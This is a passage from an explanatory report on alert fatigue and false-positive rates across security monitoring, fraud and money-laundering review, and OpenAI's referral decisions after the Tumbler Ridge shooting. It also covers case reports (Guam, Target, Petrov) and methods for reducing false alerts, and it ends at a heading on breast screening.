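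| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The researchers counted an attack as "true" only if the centre's staff had recorded in a forensic report that the attacker got into a system or caused damage. They then looked for alerts from the same day that involved the attacker's or the victim's network address.

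All 1,114 alerts in the top row came from three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. In November 2021 an intruder got into a database through an account with no password, then used the machine to attack computers elsewhere. Zeek raised a separate alert for each of 1,069 attempts to log in to other systems. It summarises many network scans in a single alert. If it had done the same with these attempts, the share of alerts linked to true attacks would have fallen from 0.008% to 0.0003%, even though the attacks would have been the same and the analysts' job would probably have been no harder.

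All the alerts with a known link to a successful attack fell on three days, so it is also misleading to describe 0.01% as a share of daily alerts. On the day of the database attack, about 6% of alerts were related to it. On the days of the other two attacks, 12 of 17,946 alerts and 1 of 24,921 were related. The remaining 575 days had no such alerts.

The PPV depends even more on the definition of a real event. It rises from 0.008% to 27% if failed attacks count, and could be as high as 51% if all the unknown alerts were also attacks. Nearly all the failed attacks in the table were scans, in which someone probed the network for weaknesses, and a router blocked them automatically. Like many of the heart alarms in San Francisco, these alerts were correct, but the staff didn't need to act on them.

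The router handled 45% of alerts without human involvement, leaving about 13,800 a day. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 1,150 hours a day, so nine people can't have examined them all individually. Yang and colleagues don't report how many the analysts opened. Their study is therefore good evidence about the mix of alerts at one centre, but it can't show how often analysts dismissed a real alert.

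The centre recorded 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and Zeek detected seven. Zeek raised no relevant alerts for the other four, which account holders or other outside sources reported. It mostly detected what intruders did after they got in. In the database attack, it raised the first alert about two minutes after the break-in, at 3:44 in the morning, and an analyst cut off the machine at 7:11. The delay may have been due more to the hour than to fatigue. In the centre's records since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most of them during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning.

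### What analysts mean by a false positive

The best-known number in this field comes from the title of an interview study, *99% False Positives*. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21, and some people may have done both. The interviewees came from seven centres, five of them in Britain, and were recruited through senior contacts rather than at random.

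The 99% figure was one lead analyst's description of the alarms at their own centre, not a measurement. In the survey, one person said that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another said that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

Some of the variation may come from the term itself. Like the hospital researchers, interviewees distinguished false alarms from correct alarms that needed no action. One called an alarm a "benign trigger" when the rule matches what it should but the organisation accepts the activity. For example, a rule might correctly flag an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided not to update. The distinction is not always clear. One customer sold a drop-leaf table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a command that attackers use to delete data. The words matched the rule, but a better rule would have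 excluded them when they were part of a furniture order.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most false positives are benign triggers, but their direct evidence is thin and comes largely from one incident responder's experience that benign triggers are very common. The Illinois records provide better support. Even if every alert of unknown cause were a false alarm, benign triggers would outnumber false alarms two to one.

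More than 90% of the benign triggers in Illinois had one of three causes: security tests the centre arranged with outside firms, failures in the logging system, or websites it hosted for other organisations. Benign triggers would still outnumber the alerts of unknown cause without the logging failures, which have nothing to do with intruders and which some analysts wouldn't call security alerts.

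The distinction between benign triggers and false alarms might also explain an earlier disagreement. In 2019 Kokulu and colleagues reported that the 18 centre staff they interviewed weren't especially worried about false positives. But in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 14 of 20 people agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Someone who uses "false positive" only for an alert caused by a faulty rule could find the workload exhausting without blaming false positives for it.

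An analyst has to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team was suspicious when a customer's network went quiet on a Friday, until they learned that the customer didn't work on Fridays. Another team investigated unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool, which colleagues had installed without telling them. Being better at recognising attacks would not have helped the analysts settle either case.

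The same alert can also be a true positive in one organisation and a benign positive in another. Microsoft's GUIDE dataset contains about a million security incidents that customers graded as true positives, benign positives or false positives, according to *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024). An incident can include several alerts, so the unit again differs from Zeek's. *HESP* (2026), a paper on automated triage, describes a planned test on GUIDE that was paused because the grades reflect "organizational policy". A share of true positives calculated from GUIDE would therefore depend partly on how common attacks were and partly on what the customers had decided to tolerate.

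Analysts' reports are probably least reliable on missed attacks, because analysts deal with false alerts all day but learn about a miss only if someone else finds the intruder. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether monitoring tools frequently failed to detect events, 5 people agreed, 6 disagreed and 9 were neutral. In Illinois, Zeek missed 4 of 11 known successful attacks.

### Why surveys of ignored alerts are weak evidence

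Security companies often publish surveys in which staff say how many alerts they ignore, but the question is hard to answer accurately. A member of the Illinois team, for example, could say 45%, because the router handled that share without the team, or 49%, because that share was harmless. The person could also defend an answer of 96%, because even if all nine staff spent eight hours only opening alerts, at five minutes each, they would get through less than 4% of the daily total.

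Respondents also have to estimate from memory, and they know least about alerts they never opened. A company that sells software to reduce alerts has a reason to choose questions that make the problem look large, and its customers may have bought the software because they had more alerts than most. The answers could still be accurate, but someone would need to check them against a log before treating them as measurements.

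Surveys are more useful for finding out how people feel about their work. In a presentation of the Illinois study, Yang and colleagues cite an industry report in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt that their team was overwhelmed. This finding doesn't show that the staff dismissed any real attacks.

### Reports of suspected money laundering

Banks use similar detectors to look for money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. A rule might flag a customer who makes many cash deposits just below a reporting limit. An analyst reviews the account and either closes the alert, usually with a written reason, or refers it to be reported to a government agency. Documenting the decision makes these alerts slower to dismiss than a pop-up warning on a doctor's screen.

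Banks can easily count the share of alerts that lead to a report, but this share is not the PPV, because a report means only that the bank found the activity suspicious, not that a crime took place. The bank may never hear what investigators concluded.

The share of alerts that become reports can differ widely from the PPV. In an invented example, a bank reviews 1,000 alerts and files 50 reports, 10 of which concern real money laundering. Another 5 real cases are among the 950 alerts it closed. The bank knows that 5% of the alerts became reports, but not that the PPV is 1.5% or that its analysts recognised two thirds of the real cases.

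The share can also change without any change in the detector. A bank may be fined for failing to report a launderer, but it usually loses little by reporting an innocent customer in good faith. If managers became more nervous about fines and told analysts to report anything doubtful, the 50 reports might become 100, and the detector would appear twice as good even though it had flagged the same customers.

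### Checking more transactions to review fewer

Payment companies have somewhat better information, because customers often complain about charges they didn't make. But the complaints can take weeks to arrive, and if a company blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, examined how much human review a company needs when it relies on random audits to fill this gap. A model gives each transaction a fraud score. The company may approve low-scoring transactions automatically only if audits of past transactions provide strong evidence that no more than a set share of them are fraudulent. Analysts carry out the audits and review every transaction that the company can't yet approve or block automatically.

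Deng simulated this system on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online purchases, with a limit of 2% fraud among automatic approvals and a three-day wait for each audit result. As the audit rate increased, total human review fell and then rose. The last two columns below can be calculated from Deng's totals because audits add work only when they fall on transactions that would otherwise be handled automatically.

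| Audit rate | Total reviewed by people | Not yet safe to automate | Audits of automated transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

At an audit rate of 5%, the company has too little evidence to approve some groups of transactions that are safe enough. Doubling the rate to 10% frees 8.5% of all transactions from routine review but requires auditing another 4.7%. Doubling it again to 20% frees only another 2.8% and requires auditing another 9.1%. The second doubling helps less because the company has already automated most of what it safely can, and the extra audits mainly confirm what it knows.

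The best audit rate depends on how strict the limit on the fraud rate is. An audit of 149 randomly chosen transactions that finds no fraud is enough to show with 95% confidence that the fraud rate in a group is below 2%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Deng's method requires more because it tests many thresholds repeatedly. On a set of European card payments with a limit of 0.1%, analysts still had to review nearly everything when audit rates were low. Even when audit results arrived immediately, the lowest workload on that data was 28.4%, at an audit rate of 20%.

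Fraud made up 3.7% of the online purchases in the test period, so it was not very rare. If it affected only 1 transaction in 10,000, the company could approve every transaction without review and stay well within a 2% limit, so a useful limit would have to be much lower. To show that fewer than 1 in 20,000 automatic approvals were fraudulent, the company would need to audit about 60,000 of them and find no fraud.

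These results also come from simulated audits without real analysts. The calculation treats every audit as correct and every review as the same amount of work, so it omits errors that tired or discouraged reviewers might make. The rise and fall in workload should still occur without these simplifications, because it follows from the diminishing value of extra evidence, but the best rate for a real company could be quite different from 10%.

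### Items that nobody labels

Deng also proves that past audits alone can't establish how much fraud there is among today's automatic approvals. The records are consistent with none or all of those transactions being fraudulent, unless the company assumes a limit on how quickly fraud can change. Some change is likely. Among the labelled transactions in a cryptocurrency dataset that Deng used, the illicit share was 9.7% in the earliest period, 14.9% in the next and 6.3% in the last.

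Alert records are missing more information, because teams seldom check items that the detector didn't flag. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of a million items, and careful reviewers find that 20 of those flagged are real. The PPV is 2%, but the base rate and the hit rate also depend on how many real events the detector missed.

| Real events among the unflagged items | Base rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
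| 0 | 20 in a million | 100% |
| 80 | 100 in a million | 20% |
| 980 | 1,000 in a million | 2% |

The team would have the same alert records in all three cases. Checking a random sample of unflagged items helps little unless the sample is very large. If the team checked 3,000 of them and found no real events, nearly 1,000 could remain among the rest, since a sample of that size would miss them all about 5% of the time. The team would need to check nearly 300,000 items to rule out more than 10 missed events.

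Axelsson had to estimate the base rate for his hypothetical installation, and a modern security centre may still have to estimate its own, even with millions of logged alerts.

Unopened alerts cause a similar problem for the PPV itself. Imagine a team that receives 1,000 alerts, opens the 200 with the highest scores and finds 10 real events. The PPV is 5% among the alerts it opened, but would probably be lower among the other 800. If the team records all 800 as false, it gets a PPV of 1%, which is the lowest the PPV for all 1,000 alerts could be. Using those records to train a new model would also train it to classify real events with low scores as harmless.

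This gap takes less work to close, because real events are much more common among alerts than among unflagged items. If the team opened 100 of the remaining 800 alerts at random and found 2 real events, it could estimate that the 800 contained about 16, more than it had found in the alerts it had already reviewed. An estimate based on two events is rough, but the team would know that it was missing real events.

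## Case reports of alerts that were dismissed or switched off

Case reports can sometimes explain why someone dismissed an alert, because an investigator, a journalist or a court has examined the decision in detail, whereas alert logs can record thousands of dismissals without the reasons. The reports follow a single alert from the machine to the people who received it and show where the response stopped.

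### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had written about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home and then six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban 11 days later, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

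In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. They decided that she had broken the rules but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

The detector therefore worked in this case, and the reviewers took its alert seriously enough to ban the user. Some employees wanted to alert the police as well, according to the Indian newspaper Mint's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, which relied on people familiar with the matter. They saw the user's descriptions of gun violence, written over several days, as a sign of possible real violence. OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting the police.

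Accounts differ on who made that decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal who survived the shooting sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. The new suits claim that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to call the police, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI denies this. Brian Fishman, its head of strategic risks policy, has since attributed such judgment calls to experts on the legal team, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. He was testifying to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls in 2024.

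The reviewers opened the alert and staff argued about what to do, but a strict threshold stopped the referral. A reviewer with fewer alerts to read would have had to apply the same threshold, so none of these accounts points to alert fatigue.

OpenAI has a system for detecting people who open new accounts after a ban, but O'Leary wrote that the company found the banned user's second account only after her name became public. Mother Jones describes conversations about firearms that continued until the month of the shooting. Several of the most alarming ones took place in September 2025 or later, so anyone who reviewed the first account in June could not have read them.

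### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

Mint reported that OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. Staff from several departments met one summer to work out the criteria for referrals, using about 10 cases as examples. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed internally.

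In one case, OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. In another, a teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and as far as employees know, he has not committed any violence.

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She added that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Her letter, dated 26 February 2026, said the work with outside experts had begun "several months" earlier, so it probably began before the shooting.

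Between July and September 2026, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals. At that pace, it would make more than 800 in a year, at least 27 times the old annual figure. The comparison is rough, because the old figure comes from unnamed sources who may have counted differently.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters and no number of arrests. It also did not give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, or the number of automated flags. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the detector flagged more people or staff referred more of those it flagged, and they cannot estimate the PPV of either the flags or the referrals.

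Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which may provide more data. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to any particular measures.

OpenAI already publishes figures on its reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Those reports usually pose an easier problem than violent conversations do, because possessing or sharing an illegal image is itself a crime, while a violent conversation is only evidence about an attack that may never happen.

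### The arguments over referring more users

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that the law should require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and health professionals must act when a patient poses a serious threat to others, but AI companies set their own reporting thresholds and face no penalty for setting them badly. The possible harms are also very unequal, since a mistaken referral may lead to an unpleasant police visit, while a missed one may lead to several deaths.

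Some referrals have led to arrests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reports that police arrested a man after OpenAI told the FBI about his alleged threats to kill his former girlfriend.

On the other side, Mint reports that OpenAI was concerned about the distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. Privacy is a broader objection, because finding more dangerous users means examining more harmless users' conversations. When OpenAI announced that it would report some conversations to the police, Techdirt, a technology blog, called this a plan to "spy on user conversations" and blamed it on demands to hold the company accountable after a teenager's suicide. People who fear a report might also stop writing about violent thoughts, leaving the detector less to find.

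Police might not be able to cope with the volume either. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that it would be impractical to report every instance of hate speech the site removes. The inquiry's barrister responded sceptically, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The objection is weaker against a narrower rule about apparent plans to kill someone, which are far rarer than hateful comments.

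A Brazilian case shows how hard it is to tell whether a referral was right. Rijo cites a report about a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If he never attacks anyone, it may be because the referral stopped him or because he never intended to.

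A legal duty to report would change the threshold, but it wouldn't make anyone better at recognising attackers. If companies faced penalties only for failing to report, they would have the same incentive as banks to report anything doubtful.

Courts have not yet decided whether such a duty already exists. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman under California law in September 2026, and according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, no court has ever applied the duty at the centre of the case to an AI company. In the suits before a federal court in California, OpenAI argued on 18 November that it should not have the same duty to warn as a psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist usually knows each patient and sees a limited number, while OpenAI monitors hundreds of millions of people it has never met. The day after that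 filing, British Columbia's departing attorney general asked the incoming government to confirm that it would continue the province's own suit (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*).

### A worked example with assumed numbers

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack in the next year. An automated system flags 90% of these attackers and one in 10,000 of the other users. It will flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, so the PPV is 0.09%.

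For ChatGPT, only the number of users is known even roughly. O'Leary's letter refers to hundreds of millions, so a billion is about right. Nobody knows how many users will become attackers, and OpenAI has not published its system's hit rate or false-positive rate. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
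| 1,000 future attackers | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Hit rate of 50% | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| One false flag per million users | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The PPV stays below 10% in every row. A much better detector might exceed 10%, but it could flag only attackers who reveal something to the chatbot, and many may not.

Staff could probably read all these flags. At five minutes each, 100,000 flags would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Even at an hour each, 50 people could do it. Deciding which users to report is harder, because nearly everyone the system flags is harmless, and some of these harmless users will have written disturbing things.

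The next table adds reviewers who are fairly good at telling attackers from other flagged users, with a d′ of nearly 3. Their error rates are also invented.

| What reviewers refer | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | PPV of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of true flags, 0.01% of false flags | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 70% of true flags, 1% of false flags | 63 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Every flag | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |

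The second policy would report 45 more attackers and 990 more harmless people than the first, or 22 harmless people for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that if a referral usually prevented the attack. Reporting every flag would add only 27 attackers and 99,000 harmless people, or about 3,700 for each additional attacker. As with the cargo and fraud detectors, the best policy depends on how bad each kind of error is, but in this case nobody has a good estimate of how much harm a mistaken police visit does or how often a referral stops an attack.

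A company with the first policy would make very few mistaken referrals but would dismiss alerts about 72 future attackers. Any of those dismissals could look as bad in hindsight as the one before Tumbler Ridge.

### An altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The air traffic control radar there had software to alert controllers when an aircraft flew dangerously low. The software covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the Federal Aviation Administration had switched off its warnings within 54 nautical miles because it had raised too many nuisance alarms. It could therefore alert controllers only to aircraft in the outermost nautical mile of its range.

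According to a simulation for the investigation, the full system would have alerted the controller about 64 seconds before the crash. The controller would still have had to warn the crew, and the crew to climb in time. The Board placed most of the blame on the captain's poorly executed approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it, and named the inhibited warning as a contributing factor.

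This is unusually good evidence that false alarms can contribute to a disaster, because investigators documented both why the agency disabled the warning and what the warning would have done. A log of responses to this warning would have contained no sign of a problem, because the controller on duty did not override or ignore anything.

### Malware alerts at Target

In November 2013 intruders used a contractor's stolen login to enter the network of Target, an American retailer. They installed malware on its payment terminals and took the details of about 40 million cards. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, reconstructs the attack. FireEye security software raised alerts on 30 November, when the intruders installed the tools to send the data out, and again on 2 December. Target did not stop the theft until after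 the Department of Justice contacted it on 12 December.

The Senate staff relied on press reports for much of this account. According to those reports, Target had also switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically. A security team might reasonably do this because automatic deletion can damage legitimate software when an alert is false, but stopping an attack then depends on a person.

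Target confirmed in a statement to journalists in March 2014 that its security team had evaluated some of the intruders' activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up. The company also mentioned the vast number of events it logs every week, which makes overload a plausible explanation. But Target didn't say how many similar alerts the team had received or what share of them had been false, and the team might have made the same decision with few alerts to review.

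Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in June 2026, OpenAI staff received a monitoring alert about a model evaluation but let the evaluation continue. In this case too, overload is unproven as the cause of the decision.

### Dismissals that leave no story

A case report can establish one way in which alerts fail. The Guam investigation shows that nuisance alarms can lead an organisation to disable a warning that it later needs. But more reports like this wouldn't show how often dismissals are mistaken, because people write them only after something has gone wrong.

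If the staff in the worked example dismissed every flag, 90 of the dismissals would be wrong and 100,000 would be right. Journalists might eventually investigate some of the 90, but would have no reason to write about a user who was flagged and then did nothing. Every dismissal reported in the newspapers would therefore be a mistake, even though 99.9% of all dismissals were correct. Anyone who judged the next flag by these stories would be neglecting the base rate.

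To judge OpenAI's decision in June 2025, we would need to know how many other users had written similar things around that time and how many of them went on to attack someone. The Texas teenager is a rare known example of such a user. By Mint's description, his conversations were at least as alarming as those on the banned account, so if OpenAI's rule had been loose enough to refer one of these users, it would probably have referred both. He became news largely because the shooting in Canada had made OpenAI's referral decisions a public issue. His case doesn't prove that OpenAI was right not to report him, since he could still commit violence, and a visit from the police might have got him some help.

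Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In experiments published by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in 1975, people read about historical events and judged how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told which outcome occurred rated it more likely than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The same bias could affect a judge, a journalist or an employee who rereads the Tumbler Ridge conversations today, especially if they also read those from after the ban.

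Knowing the outcome could also affect OpenAI's claim that its new criteria would catch the account. A fairer test would mix the account's June 2025 conversations with those from several hundred other accounts flagged that month, and give them to reviewers who didn't know what any of the users had done. This would show whether the reviewers picked out this account and how many others they would have sent to the police.

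### A correct dismissal

One of the few famous correct dismissals occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

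Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected a real American attack to involve a huge number of missiles, so five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and radar operators had not seen any missiles. Even so, he recalled being only about half sure that he was right.

His reasoning fits the odds formula well. Nuclear attacks are extremely rare, so the odds of one were low before the alert. The alert was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because a fault was more likely than an attack to produce a report of just five missiles. But the same argument would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the Americans had begun with a small one.

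People remember Petrov's decision because the alternative might have been a nuclear war, whereas an analyst who correctly closes a false alert about a stolen password has no comparable story to tell. Even Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and much of what is known about his reasoning comes from his recollections many years later, when he already knew he had been right.

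## Tests of ways to reduce the false alerts people must review

Petrov distrusted the satellite warning partly because the radar operators had not seen any missiles. Engineers can build a second check like this into an alert system, so that reviewers see only the alerts that pass both checks. They can also make the alerts more informative, resolve some of them automatically, or change what the detector monitors. Any of these changes can make the system miss real events as well as reduce false alerts, so a fair test has to count both effects.

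### A second filter

The detector with a d′ of 4 in the workload table sends reviewers 90 true and 3,280 false alerts a day. Suppose a second filter passes 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. It multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 19 and leaves about 250 alerts, 34% of them real. Review time falls from 281 hours a day to 21, but the filter dismisses four or five real events a day.

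If the owner instead raised the detector's threshold enough to miss the same number of real events, about 1,630 false alerts would remain, compared with 164 with the filter. The filter leaves fewer because it uses new evidence.

This only works if the filter's errors on harmless items are independent of the detector's. Suppose half of the false alerts come from items that look just as suspicious to the filter, so it always passes them on, along with 5% of the other false alerts. About 1,800 alerts then remain, with a PPV of under 5%, and raising the threshold would have worked slightly better. Shared misses do less damage, because the system loses nothing more if the filter can't recognise the 10 events that the detector has already missed.

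The harmless items that confuse a filter can also arrive together. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a neural network that reads the raw bytes of new program files and passes suspicious ones on for closer inspection. It passed on 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools absent from its training data. If a company's software supplier changed its tools, the filter's false alerts could rise three-hundredfold.

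*Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a filter that examines how a program was started, such as the command that launched it. On tens of millions of alerts from customers, the filter improved the signal-to-noise ratio sixfold. If that means the ratio of real to false alerts, the same improvement would raise the PPV in the example from 2.7% to 14%.

*A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes a filter that imitates analysts' past decisions and automatically dismisses alerts that seem clearly harmless. If analysts have routinely closed one kind of real alert, such a filter could learn to close it too, and the analysts would no longer have a chance to notice the mistake.

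### Alarms that show how likely the event is

A likelihood alarm gives different signals depending on how likely the event is, instead of one signal whenever the score passes a threshold. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while watching four displayed numbers for signs of an event, and an automatic monitor used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely the event was. The alarms could improve performance on both tasks and did not necessarily demand more attention.

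Grading the alerts passes on information that a simple alarm discards, though it doesn't improve the detector. In the example, the owner could label an alert "urgent" if it scores higher than the average real event and "possible" if it doesn't.

| Label | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 50 | 32 | 61% |
| Possible | 40 | 3,248 | 1.2% |
| All alerts | 90 | 3,280 | 2.7% |

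A reviewer could check all the urgent alerts in about seven hours and see more than half of the real events the detector flagged. But reviewers who came to ignore the "possible" alerts would miss the other 40 real events. Telling them that about 1 in 80 of these alerts is real might help, since people understand counts more easily than percentages.

In *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) tested likelihood alarms on 40 students who flew simulated 20-minute flights. The students kept the aircraft level and managed its fuel. When an engine alarm sounded during these tasks, they could ignore it or open a screen with more information.

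| Share of alarms that were real | Accuracy with simple alarm | Accuracy with likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An accuracy of 0.5 means that students answered true and false alarms equally often. When 90% of the alarms were real, students answered nearly all of them, which was sensible and left no room for the likelihood grades to help. When 10% were real, students with the simple alarm could hardly tell true alarms from false ones because every alarm looked the same. Their scores suggest that they answered about 42% of true alarms and 40% of false ones, compared with roughly 70% and 16% for students with the likelihood alarm. Even with the likelihood alarm, students apparently ignored nearly a third of the real malfunctions.

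In most real jobs, operators can also look at the evidence behind an alert. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared simple and likelihood alarms with and without this option. People trusted likelihood alarms more, complied with them more and did better at both the alert task and a concurrent task. Being able to check the raw data improved alert decisions with either alarm, but with the simple alarm, checking made people worse at the concurrent task, probably because they had no guide to which alerts were worth checking. Likelihood alarms combined with checking worked best.

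Both experiments support graded alerts, but more detail may not always help. In Zhou's small X-ray study, students using an aid that gave four levels of confidence did worse than the aid did alone.

### Letting the machine settle the clear cases

A system with two thresholds can dismiss items that score below the lower one, act automatically on those above the upper one, and send the rest to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out where to put the thresholds when people can review only a limited number of items. It assumes that reviewers are always right and that the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of items with a score of 30% are real.

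The value of a review is then the chance that the machine would have been wrong. The machine would dismiss an item with a 30% chance of being real, and it would be wrong 30% of the time. If the chance were 90%, it would act on the item and be wrong 10% of the time. The machine is most likely to be wrong when the chance is 50%, so people should review the items with scores closest to 50%.

The rule maximises the number of correct decisions, so it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. In the stream with 100 real events in a million items, only about 16 items a day have between a 40% and a 60% chance of being real. If people reviewed only those, the machine would dismiss everything below 40% on its own, including 58 of the 100 real events.

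Suppose instead that a miss costs $100,000, automatic action against a harmless item costs $1,000 and a review costs $20. Dismissing an item with a 30% chance of being real saves the $20 review but loses $30,000 on average. Review is most valuable when the chance is about 1%, because automatic action and dismissal then have the same average cost. Review is worth $20 whenever the chance is between 0.02% and 98%, which is true of about 15,000 items a day.

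Muric and Minton acknowledge that thresholds should differ when errors are not equally harmful, but leave this to future work. They also show that the best review region for a high F1 score, which combines PPV and hit rate, usually lies below 50%. In their simulations, the average chance that an item was a real event was at least 35%, far higher than in most alert systems.

They also applied the method to software that matches database records. They calculated an F1 score above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs, but had no correct answers to check this against. Calibration would be especially hard to check for rare events. If a score of 0.02% is accurate, a sample of 50,000 items with that score would contain only about 10 real ones.

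### Monitoring less, waiting longer and grouping alerts

An owner can raise the base rate by monitoring only the items that are more likely to contain real events. Suppose a tenth of the items in the example contains half of the real events. The same detector would produce 45 true and 328 false alerts from that tenth, so its PPV would rise from 2.7% to 12%. However, it would miss the 45 real events it previously caught in the other nine tenths.

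Delaying alerts removes those about conditions that end by themselves. Drew and colleagues calculated the benefit of their proposed 10-second delay from stored heart alarms, so nurses never worked with the delay and the estimate does not measure its effect on patients. Muting repeat alerts for a fixed period is riskier because early false alerts can mute later, useful ones, as happened in the Boston sepsis study.

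Home monitoring systems could also use information about the patient, such as whether a high heart rate is due to exercise. Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026), in *Veritas-RPM*, built a filter that does this, and it suppressed 82 of 98 simulated false alerts. The test included no real emergencies, so it did not measure how often the filter would suppress a true alert.

Security teams can group alerts about the same user or machine and add up the evidence. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) examines one such method, which gives each alert a risk score that is higher for more important machines. It cites one centre where the "true positive rate" rose from 7% to 33% and another where the "false positive rate" fell from 78% to 48%. Both rates were probably calculated as shares of alerts. These are before-and-after reports from centres that chose the method, and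 PPV could have risen even if the centres began to miss more attacks.

Canale measured both effects in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. One version grouped alerts by user or machine and gave less weight to detection rules that often went off. It produced 290 false alerts a day. Giving those rules even less weight reduced this to 30, and the system still found 62% of attacks. Another version also shared evidence between linked users and machines, and used rules adjusted to the network. It found 97% of attacks of the types that existed when the rules were tuned, but only 30% of attacks of the types added later. A team that tests a system designed to produce fewer alerts only on familiar attacks could badly underestimate how many attacks it will miss.

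### AI triage in breast screening

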